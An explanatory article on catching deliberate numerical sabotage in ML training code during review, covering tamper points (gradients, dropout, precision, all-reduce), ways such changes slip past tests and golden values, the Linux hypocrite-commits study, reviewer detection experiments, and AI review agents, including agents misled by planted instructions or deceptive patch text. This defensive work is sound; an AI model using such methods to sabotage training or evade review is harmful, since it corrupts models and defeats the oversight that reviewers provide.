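# Detecting deliberate numerical changes to machine learning training code during review

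## What would a malicious numerical change look like, and what stands in its way?

A training framework is software that computes a machine learning model's errors and adjusts the model to reduce them, often across many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. PyTorch and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM are widely used examples. Both are hosted on GitHub, where outsiders can propose a change to the source code, called a patch or pull request, and NVIDIA invites such proposals on its *Megatron-LM* page. The frameworks rely on GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices.

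Many mistakes in training code cause a crash, but a silent bug lets the program run to the end and give wrong results, so the model trains a little worse or a little differently than it should. Numerical tampering is a deliberate change to what the code computes, written to look like ordinary work. It is harder to notice when people know the right answer only approximately, as is often the case in training code.

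### One training step

A model is a large set of numbers called weights, and training repeats one short procedure many thousands of times to improve them. A model with a single weight can illustrate this procedure. Its weight is 2, and it predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. Two GPUs hold identical copies of the model and process different examples.

In the forward pass, each GPU computes a prediction. The first GPU has the input 3 and predicts 6, but the correct answer is 5. The second has the input 1 and predicts 2, but the correct answer is 4. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. With squared error, it is 1 on the first GPU and 4 on the second, for an average of 2.5. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For squared error, the gradient is 2 × (prediction − correct answer) × input, which is 6 on the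 first GPU and −4 on the second.

The GPUs then perform a collective operation, a step in which they combine or exchange data. Here it is an all-reduce, which leaves both GPUs with the mean gradient, 1. Finally, the optimizer moves the weight a small distance against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and the average loss falls from 2.5 to 2.45.

PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) describes the same sequence at full scale. The framework groups gradients into buckets and starts the all-reduce on one bucket while the backward pass is still computing gradients for others. The copies of the model stay identical because they start out identical and receive the same averaged gradients at every step. If the GPUs run their all-reduces in mismatched order, training can hang, which is obvious, or silently produce wrong results.

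GPU kernels do nearly all the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes. Random numbers set the initial weights, shuffle the training examples and drive dropout, which zeroes a random share of the model's intermediate values so that the model does not come to depend on any one of them. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Transformer Engine, its library for low-precision training, derives separate random keys for initialization and dropout from one seed.

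### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of bits. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the mantissa, which carries the digits. The standard format, fp32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers about the same range with far fewer digits, about three decimal digits instead of eight (Higham 2020, *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic*). It needs half the memory and runs faster. Both formats also have a leading 1 that isn't stored, which adds one bit of precision, so *Half Precision Arithmetic* (Higham 2018) lists 24 bits for fp32 and 8 for bf16.

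The bf16 format has eight bits of precision, so it can store every whole number up to 256 but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The exact sum of 256 and 1 is 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the number whose last bit is zero, here 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Both answers are correct bf16 arithmetic. The difference between an exact result and the nearest number the format can store is called rounding error. It makes floating-point addition non-associative, which means that the grouping can change the sum.

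The 8-bit formats, fp8, are coarser still. NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* lists two of them: E4M3, with 3 mantissa bits and a maximum of 448, and E5M2, with 2 mantissa bits and a maximum of 57,344. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, E4M3 suits the forward pass and E5M2 suits gradients, which vary more in size. Values above a format's maximum need a scaling factor. To store 1,000 in E4M3, software can divide it by 4, round 250 to the nearest available number, 256, and later multiply by 4 to get 1,024. An error of 2.4% on a single number is normal at this precision.

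GPU kernels constantly regroup sums to use many cores at once. For example, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding 100 numbers by splitting them into five groups of 20 and then adding the five subtotals. In the same article, adding eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all of them tiny. Repeating a computation can still give identical results, as one matrix multiplication did when run 1,000 times on the same data. Differences appear when a new batch size changes how a sum is split, or when cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Among the operations common in language models, Thinking Machines found cores adding to a shared total this way only in the backward pass of attention, which is part of training.

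For this reason, the PyTorch developers do not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results between releases, or even between commits (PyTorch, *Numerical accuracy*, 2021). An honest patch that speeds up a kernel will often change the last digits of its output. Tests of such code therefore accept any result that differs from the expected value by no more than a set tolerance, so a tampered result within that tolerance also passes.

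Some patches can meet a stricter standard, which is to match the old code's results bit for bit. According to PyTorch's developer log in August 2026, a new way of dividing work among GPUs in TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, did this across five kinds of parallelism. A reviewer can reasonably ask for an exact match when a patch only reorganizes code, and the comparison would then reveal any tampering that changes the results in the cases compared. A faster kernel usually cannot meet this standard.

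### Four places to tamper

The one-weight model shows what could go wrong in each part of the step, starting with the gradients. Without the leading factor of 2 in the formula above, the gradients are 3 and −2, their mean is 0.5, and the new weight is 1.95 instead of 1.9. The forward pass is unaffected, so the predictions and the loss at that step are still correct. A test that checks only those will pass, and catching the error requires calculating the gradient independently.

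Errors in randomness can also be hard to spot because each output can look correct on its own. Suppose dropout keeps each value with probability 0.9 and divides the values it keeps by 0.9 to preserve the average. A value of 9 becomes either 10 or 0, with an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the code keeps values with probability 0.8 but still divides by 0.9, the average falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Each output is still either 10 or 0, so only a count over many draws would show the difference.

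Small updates can be lost when weights are stored in low precision. If a weight starts at 256 and each of 100 steps adds 1, it ends at 356 in fp32 but stays at 256 in bf16. The same happens to the much smaller weights in real models. Just above 1, bf16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 changes nothing. Frameworks guard against this by applying updates to an fp32 copy of the weights, called master weights, and using a low-precision copy for the forward and backward passes. NVIDIA also lists operations that need high precision throughout, including the loss computation.

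A one-line change of number format can matter a great deal or hardly at all, and it is hard to tell which from the line alone. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that models trained entirely in a 4-bit format diverged, and that keeping just the last four layers in bf16 prevented this. By contrast, PyTorch by default lets some GPUs round the running total of a bf16 matrix multiplication to lower precision partway through, and PyTorch describes the effect on training as often benign.

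The remaining place to make such a change is the communication between GPUs. If the all-reduce omits the second GPU's gradient of −4 and the code still divides by two, the mean is 6 / 2 = 3, and the new weight is 1.7. Both GPUs receive the same wrong mean, so their copies of the model still match, and a check that compares the copies would pass. To catch the error, someone would have to recompute the mean from the separate gradients.

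### Aims and authors

A saboteur might have one of three aims. The first is to make the whole model worse or waste the computing time spent on it. The second is to harm one capability, such as programming, or one customer. The third is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Numerical code suits some of these attacks better than others. A matrix multiplication kernel works on arrays of numbers that aren't labeled by subject or customer, so an error in it will tend to affect everything. To harm one customer, the code needs a condition that separates that customer's runs from the rest, and a reviewer can ask why the condition is there. A backdoor is harder still, because the attacker has to get both the trigger and the response into the weights. Changing the arithmetic alone is probably a poor way to do that, and an attacker may well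 prefer another route.

The best-known accusation of deliberate interference with training is against an insider, an intern at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had fired the intern, who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued, alleging code manipulation and unauthorized modifications (Insurance Journal, 2024). Marketing-Interactive dates the events to June and July 2024 and gives the motive as anger over how the team shared its resources. It also reports that the intern denied everything and blamed a colleague. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* lists alleged methods including random delays, reversed training steps and altered model weights.

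These are allegations that someone interfered with colleagues' running jobs, and none of the reports mentions a patch that went through review. The case does offer a plausible motive and a plausible insider.

Projects extend trust according to who submits a patch. An unknown contributor starts with none. Researchers tested the Linux kernel's review process from this position in 2020, for a paper on "hypocrite commits" published in 2021. A trusted maintainer can approve other people's work, and the threshold for that status can be modest. PyTorch (2026) asks maintainers of its build and test systems to have at least six accepted commits, one of them in the past six months, and no objections from current maintainers. Someone who hijacks a maintainer's account gets the same status immediately.

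AI coding agents are the newest kind of author. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2025) recalled that earlier in 2025 the code they wrote was too sloppy for a production codebase. In *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026*, Yang (2026) wrote that many patches to PyTorch were now AI-authored. An agent could produce a harmful change because its operator wants one, because someone planted instructions in text the agent reads, or because it makes a mistake. PyTorch's main repository accepts AI-written code only if a human has reviewed it, and the person who submits the code is responsible for every line.

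Some safeguards are aimed mainly at outsiders. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) uses an AI agent to take an approved patch through its remaining tests. A maintainer's approval covers only the exact code and visible text at that moment, and the tool halts if anything arrives later from an untrusted source. It also removes text that a reviewer could easily miss, such as the contents of collapsed sections. These are sensible protections, but they would do little against a maintainer's hijacked account, which the tool counts as trusted. A planned system that will approve low-risk patches automatically has the same weakness, because Yang limits it to maintainers who already have approval rights over the files in question.

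### The checks a patch meets

People and programs review a patch before it is merged into the framework. Megatron-LM assigns expert reviewers based on which files the patch changes. Changes to the core library then get a second, lighter review, according to NVIDIA's *How to Submit a PR*. At PyTorch, human attention is scarce, and Yang describes a planned AI linter that will work through a fixed list of questions for each part of the code, such as whether a patch adds a new public function. A question about changed number formats would fit well on such a list.

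Fuller AI review already exists. Under a copy of PyTorch's instructions for it, *pr review*, the main agent launches three to eight sub-agents for a typical medium-sized patch. ROCm's *pr review*, from AMD's edition of PyTorch, also has them read the unchanged code around each edit. False alarms are a drawback. In October 2026 Edward Yang wrote in PyTorch's developer log that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been too aggressive as a reviewer and needed guidance on which problems should block a patch.

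Automated tests supplement review, and in Megatron-LM they should pass before review starts. Unit tests exercise one component at a time, such as an attention layer. Comparison runs train a small model briefly and compare the results with stored numbers from an earlier run, which Megatron-LM's developers call golden values. Petrakian's *CI/CD Guide* describes an earlier version of the rules, under which the light test trained for 4 steps and compared nothing, while the full test trained for 100 steps and checked the golden values. Contributors were supposed to request the full test for any change that could affect training numerics. Under the newer rules, in NVIDIA's *mcore-cicd*, a patch gets a small subset of tests by default and a broader set just before it merges.

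Golden values are vulnerable because they have to be updated when legitimate patches change the numbers. Petrakian's *Testing Guide* attributes a mismatch after a code change to a numerical regression and gives the remedy as downloading new values after a clean run. Once a contributor does that, the test compares the new code's results with values the same code produced. The replacement file appears in the patch, so a reviewer can insist on an explanation of why the numbers changed before accepting it.

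People can also override tests. PyTorch's merge tool waits for the required checks by default, but *Bot commands* describes a forced merge that skips them all and requires only a written reason, which is kept for auditing. The tool also makes exceptions for failures that look unrelated to the patch, though *About PyTorch CI* advises contributors to get every check to pass before merging.

The last chance to catch a malicious change comes after the merge, in the records of real training runs, such as the loss at each step, the size of the gradients and benchmark scores. These records cover the whole system at full scale, which no earlier check does, but comparing them takes a lot of compute. According to PyTorch's log from September 2026, a PyTorch developer needed four days on 512 GPUs to reproduce 23% of the published loss curve of Olmo3, an open language model. That is about 49,000 GPU-hours,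 far too much to use on each patch.

### Why intent does not show

Reviewers work mainly from a diff, the list of lines that a patch removes and adds. A missing factor of 2 looks the same in a diff whether the author left it out by accident or on purpose. Any evidence of intent would be in access logs, messages or a pattern across many patches, and investigators usually look for it only after something has gone wrong. A reviewer can determine whether the code's computation matches its description, so detecting numerical tampering during review means noticing when it doesn't.

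The history of accidental bugs is useful evidence because a check that misses an honest mistake would also miss the same mistake made on purpose. However, checks probably catch sabotage less often than accidents, because accidents fall more or less anywhere in the code, while a saboteur who has read the tests can choose a spot they do not cover.

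## What did the 2021 hypocrite-commits experiment show about review?

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel. They used false names and told nobody it was a test. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, calls this kind of patch a hypocrite commit, meaning one that fixes a small problem but creates a worse one.

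In the experiment's threat model, the saboteur was an outsider who could send only fixes of under 30 lines. The Linux kernel had more than 28 million lines of code and 22,000 contributors, and its maintainers reviewed patches largely by hand.

### Bugs with a missing piece

A C program reserves a block of memory, uses it, and then frees it for other code to use. It finds the block through a pointer, a variable that holds the block's address. If one part of the program frees the block and another part later uses an old pointer to it, the program reads or overwrites whatever is there now. Programmers call this bug a use-after-free. It can crash the machine, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it to take control.

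Wu and Lu broke a use-after-free bug into three conditions: something frees the memory, something uses it, and the use comes after the free. Thousands of places in the Linux kernel meet some but not all of these conditions and work correctly. Wu and Lu called each one an immature vulnerability because a small patch can add whatever conditions are missing. Bug-finding tools may not report such code because it has no bug yet.

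Finding candidates took little effort. Their analysis tools listed 921 places where a patch might add a free before an existing use, and 4,657 where it might add a use after an existing free. Within a week, one researcher had looked through 100 of each kind and prepared three patches.

Wu and Lu also argued that maintainers leave these weak spots in place by turning away preventive patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, rejected this in an email to Wu, which appears in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). He pointed to years of hardening features meant to limit the damage from undiscovered bugs.

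### The memory-leak patch

One of the patches added a single line to the code for text consoles. The function it changed requests two blocks of memory in turn. If the second request fails, the function returns an error without freeing the first block. The sender, "James Bond" (2020), in *tty/vt*, attached a report from the automated testing tool Syzkaller that described this as a memory leak, meaning memory the program never gives back. The new line freed the first block before the function returned.

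Within the function, freeing the block looks like ordinary cleanup. But the code that called the function has its own pointer to the block, known as an alias, and uses or frees the block after the patch has already freed it. A correct fix would free the block later, in the caller. To see the problem, a reviewer has to read code that the patch doesn't touch. Tests are unlikely to help, because the new line runs only when a memory allocation fails.

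Maintainers replied in about seven hours and rejected the patch because they recognized it as nearly identical to one that somebody else had sent in 2019. The earlier patch had passed review and been applied, but maintainers later reverted it because it caused a use-after-free.

### What the reviewers replied

In their paper, Wu and Lu say that once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the planted bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They say the maintainers agreed in all three cases. Wu and Lu (2020) repeated this account that December in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*.

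The university's April 2021 disclosure is hard to reconcile with the paper's account. The researchers had sent four patches for the study, but the paper described only three. A fifth, honest patch had gone out under a false name by mistake. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior developers, then traced each patch and published its findings in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

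| Patch | Planted flaw | What the reviewer replied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Mentions a device after its memory may be gone | Accepted it | Valid after all, and merged |
| Memory leak | Frees memory that the caller still uses | Recognized the flaw from 2019 | Rejected |
| Reference count | Gives up an object just before using it | Found a coding problem and a different bug | The researchers sent no new version |
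| Double release | Gives up an object that a cleanup function also gives up | Found a different coding problem | The sender apologized and dropped it |

The error-message patch was the only one of the four that a maintainer approved. In the email thread, *crypto* (Acosta 2020), the maintainer Herbert Xu replied, "Patch applied. Thanks." The next day the sender, using the name George Acosta, asked whether the message should come before the call that disables the device, and Xu said he didn't think it mattered. The sender gave no warning and sent no corrected version. The university says the researchers had realized by then that the patch was harmless, and concedes that the paper should have explained this. Mason and colleagues say the patch failed to introduce a bug because the researchers poorly understood how these device drivers work.

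No maintainer approved any of the flawed patches, so the researchers never had to step in after an approval. Corbet (2021) reported the same outcome in *An update on the UMN affair*, published on the Linux news site LWN. He added that "the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question", in a passage quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

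The reference-count patch may not have contained the intended bug. Linux counts how many pieces of code still need an object and frees it when the count reaches zero. The patch lowered the count and then used the object, which the university says created a use-after-free bug that the reviewer missed. A commenter called error27, apparently that reviewer, disagreed in LWN's *Comments on "Looking back at the UMN episode"* (2021). error27 wrote that the calling code still held a reference, so the count could not have reached zero. The researchers were not persuaded. If error27 is right, only one of the three patches in the paper contained the bug the paper described.

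Mason and colleagues concluded that the review process had "worked as intended", which fairly describes the outcome, since maintainers caught or ignored every invalid patch. But reviewers identified the planted bug in only one of the three flawed patches, or one of two by error27's account. A real saboteur would have fixed the other problems and resubmitted the patch with the planted bug still in it. The researchers didn't do this, so nobody knows whether a second round of review would have found the bug.

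Three patches are far too few to estimate a detection rate. For one success in three attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Even that interval assumes a random sample, and the researchers chose these patches because they looked hard to spot.

### Catch rates from accidental bugs

The percentages that people often quote from the paper come from bugs introduced by accident in the past, not from the experiment. Wu and Lu first collected 138 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced into the Linux kernel, and studied why maintainers had missed them. They then listed the features that seemed to make a bug harder to see.

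They then took separate sets of use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020. One set held bugs that maintainers had identified during review, and the other held bugs that had reached the Linux kernel. From these they calculated

catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

where N_C is the number caught and N_E the number that evaded review. The baseline rate was 56.6%. It fell to 42.0% for bugs in error paths, the code that runs only after something has gone wrong, and to 38.4% for bugs that involved aliases. For implicit release, in which a function frees memory although its name gives no hint of it, the rate was 36.3%. It was lowest, at 19.4%, for concurrency, where pieces of code run at the same time and their order can vary.

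Wu and Lu call these rates upper bounds because some merged bugs are still undiscovered, so the true N_E is larger and the true rates are lower. This would follow if they had found every bug that reviewers caught, but they may have missed some. A reviewer can point out a flaw in passing, and the patch's author can fix it in the next version without anyone calling it a use-after-free.

Suppose researchers find 20 bugs that reviewers caught and 80 that evaded review, a catch rate of 20%. If they missed another 20 that evaded review, the true rate is 20/120, or 17%. If they also missed 20 that reviewers caught, the true rate is 40/140, or 29%, which is higher than the reported rate. The reported rate is an upper bound only if the researchers found at least as large a share of the caught bugs as of those that evaded review, which the paper does not show.

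The formula also leaves out flawed patches that maintainers reject for reasons other than the planted bug. It excludes the reference-count and double-release patches because reviewers did not identify the planted bug or merge the patch in either case. The formula would therefore give a catch rate of 1/(1 + 0), or 100%, for the experiment's three flawed patches.

The percentages also call for caution because Wu and Lu give no sample sizes for them, except for indirect calls, where the program decides which function to call only as it runs. Reviewers caught 5 of 9 of those bugs, about the same as the baseline. Error paths were the second-best hiding place when judged by how long merged bugs had survived, but the worst of the four when judged by catch rate. Concurrency bugs were the hardest to catch on both measures, which is probably the most reliable finding here. In LWN's *Comments on "A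 statement on the UMN mess"* (2021), a reader called viro complained that without the data and the protocol nobody could work out what makes review succeed or fail.

Wu and Lu add that an attacker whose patch fails can try another. If reviewers caught each patch independently at the baseline rate of 56.6%, at least one of three would get through 82% of the time (1 − 0.566³). Real attempts are not independent, because a rejected contributor attracts suspicion. Developers had spotted "James Bond" as a false name by August 10, and a maintainer later ignored the honest patch sent under it. But a different maintainer properly reviewed the double-release patch, sent under the same name, at the end of the month, so a warning may not reach everyone in a project this large.

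### The ban and the second review

The experiment had been public for months before it caused a crisis. On April 6, 2021, Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, sent a faulty patch to the code for a network file system, and two of its developers objected. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that on April 20 Kroah-Hartman accused the group of knowingly submitting invalid patches. He told maintainers to reject patches from the university by default and prepared to revert 190 earlier ones. Pakki said the patches came from a new analysis tool that wasn't very accurate, but Kroah-Hartman did not believe him.

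Pakki's explanation turned out to be true. On April 22 the advisory board stated that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Experienced developers had therefore misjudged intent in both directions. In 2020 the reviewer of the reference-count patch took its sender for a beginner and, according to Mason and colleagues, spent time trying to teach the sender. In 2021 a senior maintainer mistook careless work for sabotage. Machek (2021), a kernel developer replying to the board's report, asked whether the community owed the university an apology as well.

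The second review may be more informative about the review process than the planted patches are. Developers re-examined 435 commits connected with the university, nearly all submitted in good faith. They judged 349 correct and found that 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 were obsolete, older than the research group, or withdrawn by their author.

The 39 include the harmless error-message patch, which Kroah-Hartman removed in *Revert "crypto"* (2021) because the project cannot knowingly accept anonymous contributions. That leaves 63 faulty patches, about one in seven, that had passed review the first time. This isn't a catch rate, because the board did not count the patches reviewers had rejected, and the faults varied in seriousness. Still, 38 faulty patches stayed in place until people had a reason to look again. The second look took a lot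 of work, and one commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers in the report's acknowledgments.

The university's computer science department suspended the research on April 21, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on April 26. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted it for presentation in May.

### Consent

Wu and Lu did not ask the reviewers whether they wanted to take part. The university's ethics board decided the work was not human-subjects research because it studied a process and collected no personal information. But Wu and Lu admitted in their FAQ that they had not sought approval at the start, and apologized for wasting maintainers' time. On August 27, 2020, when two of the patches were still awaiting a reply or had just received one, Wu emailed the Linux developers to ask how they handled malicious contributors, without mentioning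 the experiment.

Critics thought the ethics board was wrong. In the LWN discussion of the board's report, one of four researchers who had complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time harms them, and that deceiving people without their consent requires close independent oversight. Another reader thought it absurd to compare a few bad patches with medical experiments, and said employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each person. The reply was that nobody in the Linux project had authorized the experiment, as someone senior does for phishing tests.

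That exchange helps explain why the experiment has hardly been repeated. Reviewers who know that flawed patches are coming will look harder, so asking each of them for consent spoils the measurement. The most promising approach seems to be having a project's leaders consent on their behalf. This would suit a company that runs its own training framework better than it suits the Linux kernel, which by Kroah-Hartman's count had 4,000 developers a year from more than 450 companies. Experiments with volunteers avoid the consent problem, but volunteers know they are being observed.

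### What carries over to numerical code

The idea of an immature vulnerability also applies to training code. In the one-weight model, the all-reduce turned gradients of 6 and −4 into their mean, 1. Suppose one function adds the gradients to get 2, and its caller divides by the number of GPUs. Someone who reads only the function might think the division is missing and add it. The code would then divide twice and get 0.5. As with the memory-leak patch, the change looks right until the reviewer reads the caller. A test that runs both pieces together and compares the result with 1 would catch the error.

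The experiment is less informative about what happens after a reviewer notices something. A use-after-free has no legitimate purpose, so a reviewer who sees one will reject the patch. Even the argument over the reference-count patch was about whether the caller held a reference, which developers could check by reading the code. When a patch slightly changes numerical results, its author can attribute the difference to rounding error, often truthfully. The reviewer then has to judge whether the difference matters, which may require a long training run. If reviewers noticed half of all harmful changes and accepted an innocent explanation for half of those, they would stop only a quarter.

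Numerical code is often easier to test than the code Wu and Lu targeted. They put their bugs in error paths, which tests seldom reach, whereas much of the arithmetic in a training framework runs at every step, so a test can easily run the changed line and compare the answer with one calculated separately. This advantage disappears for code that runs only on certain hardware or with an unusual number of GPUs, unless the project tests those cases too.

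The experiment did not test trusted insiders. Maintainers wrote 47.8% of a sample of recent small patches to the Linux kernel, and 37.3% of the small patches that had introduced vulnerabilities, so familiarity with the code reduces mistakes without eliminating them. Kroah-Hartman told Wu that when he accepts work from developers he trusts, "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". He explained that he trusts them to be around to fix their mistakes. That works well for accidents, but a malicious maintainer could exploit it. A machine learning framework can reduce the risk by requiring a second person to review all changes to numerical code, whoever wrote them.

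The results are also six years old. To catch the memory-leak patch, a reviewer had to read the code around the change, and some frameworks now use AI review agents that are instructed to do this. A project that uses them may do better than the Linux maintainers did in 2020, at least at catching code that is clearly wrong once the reviewer has read the caller.

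## How often do reviewers notice subtle defects?

Controlled experiments give a better estimate of detection rates than the three Minnesota patches, because many developers review the same flawed code and researchers count how many find the flaw.

### Experiments with a known flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java patch online. The patch was about 140 lines long and managed employees' vacations. Each participant saw one of two versions, both of which failed to check the user's input. One version inserted the user's text into a database command, so an attacker could add their own commands. This attack, SQL injection, is well known. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which the user could exploit.

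Reviewers found the SQL injection flaw more often (52 of 80, or 65%) than the unchecked number (14 of 66, or 21%). The two flaws have the same cause and much the same fix, so many of the reviewers who found the SQL injection probably recognized a familiar pattern rather than working out what the code would do. Numerical tampering has few familiar patterns, so the 21% figure is the better guide to how often reviewers would notice it.

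Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the patch contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of those who had missed the flaw the first time, 13 of 28 now found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. In eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked number, participants said they had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability. Two of the Minnesota reviewers may have been distracted in the same way.

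In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) instead gave the warning before the review. Their 150 participants reviewed a 160-line Java patch for registering users. The patch wrote passwords to an error log and hashed stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
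| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this patch | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, but also giving them a checklist had no significant additional effect. More than half of those given a short checklist covering both flaws still missed the logged password.

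The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it. Maintainers know their code better but are busier. The maintainers of a training framework could still do something similar with little effort by asking reviewers of certain files to look specifically for changed results. Nobody has tested whether this works for numerical code, or whether reviewers stop noticing the request after seeing it on a hundred patches.

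### Missed defects in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied code reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* From 404,878 reviews, they identified 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They also traced known security defects back to 374 reviews that had missed them. They collected the two groups separately, so 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate, but comparing the groups can show which defects are relatively hard to notice.

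Reviewers caught 65 of 82 incorrect calculations (79%), such as a wrong buffer size, but only 1 of 17 incorrect type conversions. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers do well when a few lines of code are enough to reveal the problem. The conversion result is worrying because changing a number format in training code is a similar edit.

Paul and colleagues may have underestimated how often reviewers catch conversion defects, because they found the caught defects by searching review comments for 105 terms. These included "race", "deadlock" and "overflow", but not "cast" or "conversion", so the search could miss a reviewer who objected to a conversion in plain words. The choice of terms may also explain why reviewers in this study appear to have caught 88% of race conditions, even though concurrency bugs had the lowest catch rate in the Linux kernel.

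In their statistical model, reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when the patch touched many directories. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file were less likely to miss one, but those who had done more reviews overall were more likely to, possibly because of fatigue. The number of reviewers had no significant effect. If these results hold elsewhere, requiring a second reviewer for numerical code will help mainly when that person knows the file.

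### The Underhanded C Contest

None of these defects was designed to fool a reviewer. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent but misbehaves on purpose. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) describes the goal as a program that would pass review and whose bad behavior could be mistaken for a bug.

The 2015 task concerned nuclear disarmament. Inspectors scan a warhead to confirm that it is real before the host country destroys it. Seeing the scan would reveal design secrets, so a program compares it with a reference and answers only yes or no. Each scan is a gamma-ray spectrum, a list of counts at different energies. Contestants had to write a comparison that normally worked but would accept a fake under conditions the host country could arrange.

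*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries relied on NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer produces for 0/0. A test of whether NaN is below a threshold is always false, so a program that rejects only low scores will accept it. The judges left most of these entries off their short list, partly because programmers tend to notice a division with no check for zero.

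One runner-up's program used the same kind of rounding error that makes 256 + 1 equal 256 in bf16. It added up the squared differences between the two spectra and then subtracted the largest as an outlier. If that difference is enormous, rounding discards the others from the sum, and the subtraction leaves zero, which counts as a perfect match. The judges thought no real scan would contain such an extreme value.

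Åkesson's winning entry has 66 lines of code. Two of its files use the same name for a type of number, but the type is 8 bytes long in one file and 4 bytes in the other. When the first file passes a spectrum to the second, the second reads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. The counts are whole numbers of moderate size, so the second half of each is all zeros and has no effect. The first half is read as a valid number on a much narrower scale, so a count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5. The program also stops halfway through the spectrum, because it has already read as many numbers as it expected. A warhead with most of its fissile material missing could then look much like a full one.

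Each file looks correct when read alone, as the memory-leak patch to the Linux kernel did. A simple test with two spectra that differ only in their second halves would expose the problem, because the program would wrongly match them.

The Underhanded C Contest shows that short, readable numerical code can hide a serious flaw, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because the judges knew every entry was malicious and nobody measured how many reviewers would have approved the winner. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* lists brevity, readability and plausible deniability among the judging criteria. Contestants could also build a whole program around their trick, while someone changing PyTorch has to fit the change into existing code with existing tests and give a believable reason for it.

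### AI reviewers

The largest test of AI reviewers is CRBugBench, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 patches, each of which had introduced a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. AI agents reviewed each patch without being told that it had a bug, and succeeded if one of their top five comments identified the bug.

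The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. A version with Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found after the merge. The 64.2% figure is more relevant here because it covers bugs that a review had already missed. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Agents did worse under conditions that would suit a saboteur. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the diff than when finding it depended on other files, project knowledge or running the code. The odds were also lower for large patches and roughly halved for bug fixes, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works. Human reviewers in Chromium OS, by contrast, had 4.55 times the odds of catching a defect when the patch was a bug fix, so the two kinds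 of reviewer may complement each other. Yang and colleagues also found that agents relied on misleading patch descriptions and code comments, which a saboteur could write deliberately. On 800 patches from one company's private code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%.

How many defects an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the system. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on 174 Python patches, and the best found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judges its AI reviewer by how sensible the comments sound could badly overestimate how many defects it finds.

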